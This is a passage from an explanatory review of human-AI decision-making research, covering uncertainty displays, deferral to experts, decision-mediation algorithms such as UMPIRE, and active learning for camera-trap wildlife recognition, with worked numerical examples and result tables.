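The best size for the label sets depends on the users, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tune it using the users' answers. They assume that someone who finds the right label in a set of four would also find it in a set of two that still contains it, and that someone who misses it in a short set would also miss it in a longer one. The system can therefore infer from one answer how the person would have done under many other settings, and discard poor settings after far fewer trials. On their data, this approach found a better setting than an earlier method that relied on a mathematical model of the user. The system uses the answers to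 adjust the threshold that controls set size, but doesn't update the model that predicts the labels. It needs the true label after each answer, which many deployed systems never receive.

### Scores and hedges on chatbot answers

Some claims in a chatbot's answer may be much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers written in advance by a language model, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with less certain words in darker red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

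| Uncertainty shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| For each reasoning step | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| For each word | 57% | 89% | 65% |

No display significantly improved accuracy or helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Colouring individual words raised acceptance of the chatbot's answers by about six points, whether the answers were right or wrong. Scores for the reasoning steps made people less confident in their own decisions, but these people also followed links and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these users felt able to judge the answer from the display itself.

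The uncertainty scores may have been too poor to help. The researchers wanted to reproduce what current methods give, so they did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, and current methods often report high confidence in wrong answers. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding current scores to a chatbot, but it does not show how people would respond to scores that tracked errors closely. Each level of detail also used its own way of calculating and drawing the uncertainty, which may explain some of the differences between the groups.

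Small changes in the wording of verbal hedges matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *U-Lens* (2026) cites further studies in which verbal expressions of uncertainty affected trust, reliance and performance. Chatbots seldom hedge unprompted, since language models tend to sound decisive instead, according to research summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). If every answer carried a hedge, the hedges would not help users tell which answers to check.

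### Withholding the answer

If users follow wrong advice despite a warning, a system could hide the advice instead. Simulations of this approach usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

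Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, half the clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to withhold. The table covers only conditions that the model predicted wrongly, apart from a few correct predictions that the researchers included to imitate an imperfect filter.

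| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Left untreated despite having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 percentage points higher than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy was not (55%, against 62% without AI).

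When the model deferred on a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it. Every clinician in this group had first confirmed that a deferral did not mean this, so explaining it once was evidently not enough. Alternatively, the conditions that still had predictions may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatment rose by only two points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the others. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

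The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real uncertainty estimate would miss confident errors and withhold more correct predictions, so the effect on accuracy could be worse in practice. Participants always assessed patients without AI first, so practice or fatigue may also explain part of the difference from that baseline. An earlier conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues found that deferral could reduce the harm from wrong advice, but participants in that experiment saw either all of the model's output or none. Withholding one prediction while showing others may be what misleads people.

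### When a calibrated percentage misleads

A model's probability estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still lead to bad decisions when a user combines them with their own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) trace the problem to a mismatch between the model's confidence and the user's. The invented figures below show how this can happen with 200 patients. The model estimates each patient's chance of having a disease, and a doctor has already formed a view.

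| Model's estimate | Doctor's own view | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Unlikely | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| 40% | Likely | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| 60% | Unlikely | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| 60% | Likely | 60 | 30 (50%) |

The model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of having the disease and another 100 a 60% chance, and it is calibrated because 40 of the first group and 60 of the second have it. The doctor's view is also informative, since 58% of the patients the doctor rates "likely" are ill, compared with 42% of those rated "unlikely". Yet patients with both a 60% estimate and a "likely" rating are less likely to have the disease than patients with only one of the two. This could happen if the same harmless shadow on a scan raises both the model's estimate and the doctor's suspicion, while each also detects some real signs that the other misses.

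Suppose treating an ill patient gains 4 points and treating a healthy one loses 6, so that treatment is worthwhile above a 60% chance of disease. The best policy is to treat the patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree, which gains 100 points. But a doctor who takes a higher percentage as a stronger reason to treat cannot follow this policy. If they treat a patient they consider likely to be ill when the model's estimate is 40%, they will also treat a similar patient when it is 60%. Such a doctor can gain at most 40 points, by treating everyone except the patients they consider unlikely to be ill and for whom the model's estimate is 40%.

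Alignment here means that the true chance of disease never falls as the doctor's confidence and the model's both rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that without alignment, any rule that always treats higher confidence as stronger evidence can fall short of the best decisions. People seem to follow such rules. In data on their confidence before and after AI advice, a higher score from the model went with a larger upward shift in people's confidence, regardless of their initial confidence. Alignment was violated in three of the tasks, which involved art, sarcasm and census records. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also links the usefulness of advice to alignment.

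One remedy is to ask for the doctor's view before showing the model's estimate. The system could then show the rate for the matching row of the table, such as 75% instead of 60%, if each row had enough past cases to estimate it.

### How few systems model the user

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people and found that only ten modelled uncertainty on the human side, such as whether a person relies on the system too much or knows when to delegate. Those ten mostly used broad personality traits, people's own reports or how often people followed the system's advice. Only 11 of the 50 tracked people beyond a single episode, so there is little evidence on how reliance changes over months of use.

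The review sorts the ways a system can intervene into seven families:

- changing what information or explanation the user sees;
- adding friction, such as a step that makes the user think before accepting advice;
- deferring or routing a case to someone else;
- asking for help or clarification;
- changing when advice arrives;
- adjusting how much a machine does by itself or how wide a safety margin it keeps;
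- guiding a group discussion, for instance by prompting quiet members.

Most studies tested one of these factors at a time, so it is hard to say whether a hospital would gain more from a better uncertainty display or from showing the same one earlier. Moghaddam and Alipour also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The emotion and name tasks in the prediction-set trial fit that pattern.

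### Choices for designers

The rule for when to interrupt a busy expert currently rests on theory and simulation. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error threshold for deferring should depend on how many cases are already waiting. With the earlier costs of 50 for an error and 5 for a review, deferral is worthwhile above a 10% chance of error. If adding a case to the queue also causes delays that cost 5, the threshold rises to 20%. The paper's simulations used language models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right.

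For users who see every case, the experimental evidence on when to show advice is mixed. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, cited by Moghaddam and Alipour, found that clinicians did better when advice was available from the start than when it came after their own first reading. But a system would need to ask for the user's view first to be able to correct a misaligned percentage. A designer choosing between the two has to rely on judgement, so a trial on the actual task would be worth running. The evidence for adding friction is firmer, since experiments show that it reduces over-reliance, but users like it less.

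The experiments give little reason to show more detail about uncertainty. Shorter prediction sets helped people more than longer ones, and marking uncertainty word by word led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. When a system withholds part of its advice, it could name what still needs checking, for example "pneumonia not assessed", and repeat this for every patient. This suggestion is a judgement based on the rise in missed treatment, because Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording.

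Whether to let users overrule the system depends on what they know that it doesn't. The evidence for restricting them comes from members of the public labelling noisy photographs. The model was more accurate than they were, and they had no extra information. A doctor, however, can examine the patient or ask about symptoms missing from the record. Letting doctors overrule the system is therefore a reasonable judgement, but no experiment described here tested it with prediction sets. A hospital could record each time a doctor chose an answer outside the set and later check how often the doctor was right.

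None of these experiments compared ways of collecting corrections, so advice on making them easy is also a matter of judgement. The easiest corrections to collect are those users make anyway, such as choosing a different label or editing a draft. Moghaddam and Alipour describe systems that learn people's preferences from their ordinary edits. Accepting an answer is much weaker evidence than editing it. In the chatbot experiment, half the answers were wrong by design, and about 40% of the answers people accepted were wrong. A system that treated every acceptance as confirmation would add those errors to its training data. To avoid this, it could occasionally ask a second person who has not seen the model's answer, though this would require another review.

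## Algorithms that choose between the user, the model and an expert

Displays and warnings leave the decision to the user, but an algorithm can decide, case by case, whose answer to act on. Some of these algorithms choose between a model and an expert, while others also take account of a user who has already answered.

### Who is likelier to be right

Deferring to an expert whenever the model's uncertainty passes a threshold relies on the expert doing better in those cases. But the expert may do worse in some of them, or do better in cases where the model is confident. Suppose a model and a radiologist read two kinds of X-ray, and the system defers to the radiologist whenever the model's confidence is below 80%.

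| Kind of X-ray | Model right | Radiologist right | Who decides under the threshold | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 70% | 60% | Radiologist | Model |
| Hairline fracture | 85% | 97% | Model | Radiologist |

With 100 X-rays of each kind, the threshold leads to 55 errors, compared with 33 if each case goes to whichever of the model and the radiologist is more likely to be right. The model is less sure about the blurred images, but the radiologist is even more likely to misread them.

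Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 and showed that taking an expert's strengths and biases into account could improve both accuracy and fairness, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. The training tries to minimise

average error = average of [(1 − r) × (model wrong) + r × (expert wrong)]

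where r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not, and each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The lowest error comes from deferring whenever the expert is likelier to be right than the model, whereas Chow's rule compares the model's chance of error with a fixed cost.

Training methods cannot minimise this error directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag solved the problem in 2020 by giving the network one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary classes. For each training case, the loss is

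−log(probability of the true class) − (expert right) × log(probability of "defer")

The second term counts only when the expert answered correctly, so the "defer" output grows on cases the expert handles well. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, and the expert is right on 80% of such X-rays. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" settle in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80. "Defer" is the largest, so the system defers. If the expert were right on only 60%, the system would answer "pneumonia" itself.

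The method needs a training set with both the true label and the expert's answer for every case, and its objective includes no penalty for using the expert's time.

### A mediator that sees the user's answer

A new clinic has no such training set, but its users, such as junior doctors, reach a decision before anyone consults a specialist. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes a system for this situation that starts with one labelled example per class and learns while it works.

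Their running example is the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. A junior doctor classifies a patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. An algorithm called the mediator sees the patient's data and this diagnosis, and it has a predictive model of its own. It can accept the diagnosis, replace it with the model's, or request an examination by a senior doctor, whose answer then stands. The expected cost for each patient, which Jarrett and colleagues call the system risk, is

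P(accept) × (user's chance of error)
+ P(replace) × (model's chance of error + cost of replacing)
+ P(request) × (cost of requesting)

An error has a penalty of 1, and the other penalties are fractions of that. The penalty for accepting is the risk that the user is wrong. The penalty for replacing is the risk that the model is wrong, plus an amount for making the junior doctor reconsider. Requesting has a penalty only for the senior doctor's time, because the formula assumes that the expert is always right. The mediator is designed to keep the total penalty low over all patients, starting with the first, so it has no practice period in which errors don't count.

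The mediator gets the true answer only when it requests one from the expert. When it accepts or replaces a diagnosis, it gets no new training example and no signal of whether the decision was right. The Dutch screening system would have the same problem with the mammograms that it cleared on its own.

Suppose the mediator has to choose one action for a whole group of similar patients. Users diagnose 70% of them correctly, and the model 80%. The penalty is 0.05 for replacing a diagnosis and 0.30 for a request.

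| Action | Chance of error | Fee | Expected cost | Cost if the new label is worth 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the user's answer | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Replace it with the model's | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Request the expert | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Replacing has the lowest loss for these patients alone, but the expert's answer also becomes a training example. If that example prevents later errors with a total loss of 0.10, the net loss from a request falls to 0.20 and requesting becomes the best action.

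For a single patient, the user's and the model's chances of being right depend on each other. If they give the same diagnosis, both are right or both are wrong, and accepting the user's diagnosis avoids the fee for replacing it. If they disagree, at most one of them is right, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Jarrett and colleagues take both chances from the model. If it gives "mildly impaired" 80%, "normal" 15% and "at risk of dementia" 5%, and the junior doctor says "normal", accepting has an expected cost of 0.85 and replacing 0.25.

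This calculation leaves out how accurate the junior doctor is. Suppose she is right 90% of the time whatever the true diagnosis, splits her errors evenly between the other two diagnoses, and makes her mistakes independently of the model's. Combining her answer with the model's probabilities by Bayes' rule then gives a 76% probability that "normal" is correct. Accepting her answer would have the lowest expected loss, 0.24, but the mediator would overrule her. Learning-to-defer methods estimate a person's reliability, and a mediator could estimate its users' reliability from the cases where the expert has supplied the true answer.

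### Paying for a label that prevents later errors

A mediator that considers only the current patient may stop learning too soon, because even slight overconfidence in a wrong answer can keep it from calling in the expert.

Bandit algorithms are the standard tools for choosing actions while learning how rewarding each one is. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who must sometimes try an unfamiliar machine to find out whether it pays better. When there are three diagnoses, the mediator has five actions: accept, request, and impose each of the three diagnoses. The gambler sees the result of every pull, but the mediator gets feedback only when it makes a request. A bandit algorithm that tried imposing "mildly impaired" on a puzzling patient would risk a wrong diagnosis and learn nothing. Some bandit algorithms deliberately estimate the value of uncertain actions optimistically.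 In this setting, that optimism leads to fewer requests, because a request has a known fee while the other actions look better than they are.

Making extra requests at random avoids exploration that teaches nothing, but it spends some of the expert's time on patients whom the model already diagnoses well. The method that Jarrett and colleagues propose, UMPIRE, instead applies a discount to the cost of a request:

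adjusted cost = (1 − discount) × cost of requesting

The discount grows with epistemic uncertainty, which UMPIRE estimates as an ensemble does, by measuring how far many plausible versions of the model disagree about a patient. Early on, the versions disagree about most patients, so most requests get a large discount. As the model improves, they disagree less and the cost rises towards the full fee.

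In the worked example, a label worth 0.10 takes a third off the fee of 0.30. Under the paper's default setting for three diagnoses, that discount corresponds to a disagreement of about 0.22 bits, out of a possible 1.58. The formula comes from a proof that the level of disagreement limits how much a label can reduce the model's expected error. It therefore reflects the most that the label could help, which may be well above what it will help. It also ignores how many patients are still to come, so a clinic that closes next week would get the same discount as one that will use the model for ten years.

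If all the versions share the same confident error, there is no discount, and the algorithm may not consult the expert because of the full fee. Jarrett and colleagues suggest adding a small probability of a request on every case as a spot check.

### What the UMPIRE experiments found

Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six tasks, including diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and grading lung disease in patients from the UK Cystic Fibrosis Registry. They ran each task ten times, with 2,000 cases per run, except for one artificial task with 500. UMPIRE had lower total costs than the other methods on all six tasks, after subtracting the costs of an ideal mediator with a fully trained model.

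One comparison tests whether it matters which patients the expert sees. A rival method made requests about as often as UMPIRE, and its rate declined in the same way over time, but it chose its extra requests at random. The table gives the average number of mistakes per 2,000 patients.

| Mistake | Alzheimer's, random requests | Alzheimer's, UMPIRE | Cystic fibrosis, random requests | Cystic fibrosis, UMPIRE |
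|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong user answer | 128 | 90 | 93 | 80 |
| Replaced an answer when an ideal mediator would not have | 211 | 130 | 198 | 132 |
| Made no request when the user and the model were both wrong | 175 | 125 | 155 | 119 |

The two methods used about the same amount of expert time, so the difference comes from UMPIRE's choice of cases. Its advantage was largest when requests were expensive. It shrank when the researchers made the expert's labels noisier, because noise makes it harder to tell lack of knowledge from real ambiguity.

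The patients' records were real, but no clinician took part. The recorded diagnoses stood in for the expert, and the researchers simulated the users by randomly altering the correct answer with a probability of 50%. Further tests raised this probability to as much as 100% but never lowered it, so the experiments do not show what happens to a user like the junior doctor who is right 90% of the time. The researchers also assumed that users always comply when the mediator replaces their answer. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that people may not follow a model's recommendations even when the model is accurate. They also warn that a system that learns from scratch may perform poorly at first, and suggest training it on existing data before use.

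### Experts who are wrong or unsure

The result of the worked example depends on the assumption that the expert is always right. If the expert errs on 10% of these patients, the expected loss from a request is 0.30 for the request itself plus 0.10 for the expert's errors. Even if the label is still worth 0.10, the net loss is 0.30, which is higher than the 0.25 from replacing the user's answer. Requesting is the best action only if the expert errs less than 5% of the time. A wrong label may also have negative value, because the model will learn the mistake and repeat it.

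An expert may be unsure of an answer but have no way to say so. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) studies models that first predict features a person can recognise, such as a lung lesion on an X-ray, and then base the diagnosis on those features. A radiologist can correct a feature, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Most work on such models assumes that the person is always certain and correct. Collins and colleagues let the radiologist enter a probability, such as 60%, instead of choosing between "present" and "absent".

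In simulations with chest X-rays and with images built from handwritten digits, corrections helped much less when they were uncertain. The models had been trained only on definite labels and performed poorly when given uncertain ones. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, even when the level of uncertainty differed between training and use, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

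How a system asks people about their uncertainty also matters. In a well-known set of bird photographs, annotators marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these marks, an engineer has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues note that this choice affects performance. They built a tool that collects probabilities directly and used it to gather a new set of labels from people. A mediator could also ask its expert for a probability and store that as the training label, though UMPIRE as published records only a single answer.

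### Choosing among several experts

A clinic with several specialists must also decide which one to ask. Suppose the letter-sorting machine from the opening section gives a digit the prediction set {1, 7}. One clerk reads 95% of all digits correctly but only 70% of the 1s and 7s. Another reads 85% of all digits correctly but 98% of the 1s and 7s. The letter should go to the second clerk, who is less accurate overall but more accurate on the digits in the set.

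*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) turns this into a method that needs no training beyond the original model's. If the prediction set has one label, the system accepts it. If the set has several, the system looks up how well each expert has told those labels apart in the past and asks the best one. Adding a new expert requires only a modest number of test answers from that person, whereas many learning-to-defer systems need retraining when the team changes.

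They compared the method with learning to defer, using small photographs of everyday objects and images of skin lesions. The table shows the results for one of their three models and for the most accurate learned method.

| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Sent to experts | Labels needed per expert | Skin lesions: accuracy | Sent to experts | Labels needed per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
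| Model alone | 91.68% | 0% | – | 81.15% | 0% | – |
| Best single expert | 98.95% | 100% | – | 80.58% | 100% | – |
| Learning to defer | 99.62% | 100% | 50,000 | 89.15% | 15% | 8,000 |
| Prediction sets | 99.22% | 49% | 1,500 | 89.58% | 39% | 840 |

On the skin lesions, the model and the best expert were each right about 81% of the time, but choosing between the model and several experts raised accuracy to almost 90%. On the photographs, people were so much more accurate than the model that learning to defer sent them every image. The method based on prediction sets sent them about half, and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower.

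Bary and colleagues report that, to reach the same accuracy as learning to defer, their method needs up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert. The 91.3% figure compares their 1,500 labels with the roughly 17,200 that learning to defer needed when it trained its model from scratch. The saving fell to 87% when learning to defer started from an already trained model and needed about 11,400. With many more labels, learning to defer was slightly more accurate on the photographs.

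The photographs came with real answers from 2,571 people, who labelled 200 images each, but the researchers had to generate more answers that imitated those people's typical confusions to train the learned methods. The skin-lesion experts were all simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so the gain on that task is not evidence about dermatologists. The method also assumes an expert is equally accurate on all images of the same class, whereas a real dermatologist may recognise melanomas more easily on some patients than on others.

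Specialists also go off shift and get better or worse at parts of their work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a changing team. For each case, the system checks which experts are available and either answers the case itself or picks one of them. It then receives feedback on whether the chosen answer was right. Unlike Jarrett's mediator, it gets this feedback even when it answered the case itself. It gets no feedback on how the other experts would have done.

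Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the expected extra cost over T cases, compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight, grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3. With 1,000 times as many cases, the limit on the total extra cost is therefore 100 times as high, and the limit per case falls to a tenth. To get this guarantee, the algorithm must act at random on half the cases at first, 10% by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth. It may pick a random answer or a random expert. Random answers may be tolerable for sorting news stories, but a hospital could not give patients random diagnoses. It would have to randomize only which qualified person to ask, and the proof does not cover that version.

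In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 real news stories into four categories and could defer to three artificial experts. Each expert was reliable on two categories, which changed during the run. The system continued to send most deferred stories to experts who classified them correctly. In a smaller test with people's labels for photographs, it was more accurate than a method based on the model's confidence.

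### Experts who get tired

A single expert's reliability can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops, who correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule based on a radiologist's average accuracy would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

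Mou and colleagues developed versions of learning to defer that take time into account. One learns a separate rule for each position in a work session, such as the tenth or fortieth image. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and updates its estimate of the expert's accuracy as results come in. It gets feedback on whether the expert was right only for cases it deferred, and only if someone later verifies the answer.

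The researchers tested both versions on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over a session as that of three real annotators had. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, the recurrent version raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. They then replayed the annotators' actual answers in their original order and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Each annotator had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

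Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of the session, not from following the expert's recent results. When the recurrent version received no results, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the expert had an unusually bad spell, but still added at most about 0.6 points. For an expert with a predictable working day, a rule based on the time may therefore capture most of the benefit. It would also avoid the need for a running record of each person's errors. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such a record to monitor staff.

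The medical results are less direct because the radiologist was simulated, although the chest X-rays were real. The researchers took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainees over a working week, then exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The average AUC rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. This shows that the method can exploit a strong fatigue pattern, but not how much a real department would gain. A third test, on detecting hate speech, also used simulated experts.

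When the system estimates that an expert is tired, it defers fewer cases to them, so it has fewer chances to detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check, which also provides a label for the model. Because the system makes more of the decisions when human oversight is weakest, they also recommend that experts remain able to overrule it.

### How rarely a system can ask

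A system that learns from every expert answer should need the expert less and less often. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly requests to the expert can fall if the expert is always right and, as with Jarrett's mediator, the system gets no feedback when it answers alone.

Their most cautious algorithm answers a query only when the expert's earlier answers settle it, and otherwise calls the expert. Suppose a shop's help desk gives a refund in the first weeks after a purchase and an exchange later, but the system is not given the cut-off. An expert has approved refunds on day 3 and day 21. A request on day 10 lies between them, so the system can safely approve it. A request on day 26 lies outside that range, so it goes to the expert. If the expert approves it, the range grows to days 3 to 26. With more than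 one measurement per query, the range becomes a shape around all the points that received the same answer, and the system calls the expert whenever a query falls outside every shape.

With a single, finely graded measurement and two equally common answers, this takes about 25 calls in the first 1,000 queries and only about nine more in the next 9,000. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth with one measurement. With d measurements, their bound on the total cost grows as the d-th power of the logarithm of the number of queries. For 1,000 queries and five measurements, that power exceeds 15,000, so the bound doesn't help estimate how many of the 1,000 queries need an expert. The power would be far larger for systems that process text, which usually represent each query with hundreds of numbers.

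For such systems, the researchers assume that queries with the same answer form well-separated clusters. An algorithm can then ask the expert until it has located the centre of each cluster, and answer each later query with the answer of the nearest centre. The cost depends mainly on the number of possible answers. The researchers also offer an adjustable version of the cautious algorithm, which guesses when a query lies close enough to a known shape and had the lowest costs in their tests on real question-answering datasets. These algorithms save expert time by accepting some risk of error.

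The bounds on cost also assume that queries keep arriving from the same source. If the help desk starts receiving new kinds of question, the cautious algorithm calls the expert more often, because the questions fall outside the known shapes. This costs more but is safe. But if the shop shortens its refund period to 14 days, the algorithm keeps approving refunds on day 20 without asking anyone, and no feedback reveals the mistake.

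A learned deferral rule is less safe with new kinds of case, because its estimates of both the model's and the expert's accuracy come from old cases. As a precaution, the system could first check whether a case resembles its training data, as COMPOSER does, and compare the model with the expert only when the case is familiar. It could send unfamiliar cases straight to the person with the best general record. A sudden change would then produce a surge of requests for expert help, so the organisation would need spare experts or a way to decide which cases could wait. Neither the check nor the comparison would detect the new refund period, since a request on day 20 looks the same as before. The shop would have to tell the system about the change or have someone review a sample of the refunds the system approved alone.

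## Image recognition that sends unsure cases for labelling: wildlife cameras and factory tools

Ecologists fix motion-activated cameras, known as camera traps, to trees and leave them running for months or years. A survey with about 80 cameras can produce millions of photographs a year. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate that one trained expert would need around 200 working days to label a million of them. A recognition model can process a million in a day on a desktop computer, but its accuracy drops when the cameras move, the vegetation changes or a new species arrives, and such changes are routine.

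### Why wildlife models need repeated updates

A camera trap stays in one place, so thousands of its pictures share the same trees and rocks. A model can learn to associate a species with that background, which stops working when ecologists put a camera somewhere else. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) trained six networks on images from 36 places in a Parks Canada dataset. The best one named the species correctly in 95.6% of images from places it had trained on, but in only 68.7% of images from new places.

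In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 studies and found that systems' performance fell by between six and nearly seventy points on data from outside their training. The smallest drop came from a worldwide model that researchers had adapted to 15 Australian species and tested at new camera locations. The largest came from a model that was 85% accurate on African images and 16% accurate on American ones. The background explains much of the problem. In one study, cutting the animal out of its background raised the share of correct identifications from 57% to 95%.

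Cameras that never move have a milder version of the same problem. Alsini describes a model that detected animals at watering fountains in Texas. It correctly recognised 96% of the pictures without an animal in 2017, but only 78% at the same sites in 2019.

New species cause a different kind of error, because a model cannot identify a species that is not among its categories. In Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, where Miao and colleagues worked, leopards have returned on their own and conservationists have reintroduced African wild dogs. Rare species are also hard for a model to learn. The Gorongosa dataset has about 50,000 images of baboons, warthogs and waterbuck, but only 22 of pangolins.

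### Retraining on doubtful images

If people had to label every new picture before each update, the model would save them no work. Active learning reduces the effort by choosing which examples people label. Its simplest form, uncertainty sampling, chooses the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain.

Miao and colleagues built this into a cycle that repeats whenever a new batch of images arrives:

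1. The current model labels every image and computes a confidence score.
2. People label the images that score below a threshold.
3. The system accepts the other predictions unchecked and treats them as if they were human labels. Researchers call these pseudo-labels.
4. Engineers retrain the model on both kinds of label and use it for the next batch.

Instead of softmax probabilities, Miao and colleagues use an energy score, which depends on how large the network's raw scores are:

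confidence = T · log(Σ exp(raw score / T))

where the sum runs over the categories and T is a constant. Take T = 1 and a model with only two categories. It gives one image raw scores of 12 for baboon and 7 for warthog, and another image 5 and 0. Softmax uses only the difference between the scores, so both images get a 99.3% probability of showing a baboon. The energy-based confidence is about 12 for the first and 5 for the second. With a threshold of 10, the second image would go to a person, because it does not look much like either animal.

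The researchers also trained the model to give low confidence to 14 held-back categories, including bats, snakes and pangolins. It then flagged 90.1% of further images from those categories, compared with 59.3% when they used softmax. This was a fairly easy test, since the model had been trained on images from the same 14 categories. The second batch introduced 15 categories that were not in the training data, and the model flagged 75.7% of their images.

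### What the Gorongosa experiment found

The first model sorted images into 26 categories, including empty images and fires as well as animals. On the second batch, it made high-confidence predictions for 78.7% of the images, and 92.4% of those predictions were correct. People labelled the remaining 21.3%. The table compares the retrained model with one trained by a standard method with human labels for the whole batch.

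| Category | Images in the batch | Labelled by people in the cycle | Accuracy with every image labelled | Accuracy with the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbuck | 17,938 | 2,079 | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Warthog | 17,400 | 4,224 | 87.4% | 79.7% |
| Vervet monkey | 739 | 263 | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Aardvark (new) | 235 | 128 | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| Slender mongoose (new) | 165 | 157 | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Serval (new) | 41 | 32 | 45.0% | 60.0% |
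| Average of all 41 categories | – | 21.3% of images | 75.8% | 77.2% |

The average in the last row counts each category equally, so the 41 serval images carry as much weight as the 17,938 waterbuck images. The model from the cycle did better on most of the rare species and worse on all eight of the most common categories. When categories are weighted by their number of images, it scores nearly six points below the model trained with full human labels. A team looking for rare animals might accept this, but one that mainly counts waterbuck should not expect the same accuracy with a fifth of the labelling.

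The gains on rare species may not come from the choice of images either, because the cycle also used a technique that helps the model learn categories with few examples, and the comparison model did not. Miao and colleagues did not run the cycle with the same number of randomly chosen images, a test that would have shown how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

The researchers made the two batches by randomly dividing pictures that the same 60 cameras had taken between 2016 and 2019, so the batches were not real seasons, and the second had new categories but no new places. They later ran the updated model on 623,333 new images from the same sites. The model was again confident in its labels for 78.7% of them, which left about 133,000 for people to label. At the estimated rate of 5,000 a day, this would take one expert 27 working days instead of 125 for the full set, though doubtful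 images probably take longer than average. The model flagged 20 of the 24 new images of wild dogs and four of the five of leopards. The researchers propose retraining the model again on this batch but do not report doing so.

### Later systems

Many projects now start with a model trained on images from many places and adapt it to their own site. Alsini recommends this approach and planning for people to label a few hundred local images. One of the reviewed systems identifies small Arctic mammals in camera boxes and accepts labels automatically above a confidence of 0.9. Its accuracy was 98.2% originally but 82.1% in two new study areas. Retraining on 3,276 of more than 400,000 new images raised accuracy to 94.8%. The share of labels above the 0.9 threshold rose from 73.7% to 94.9%, so people had far fewer images to check.

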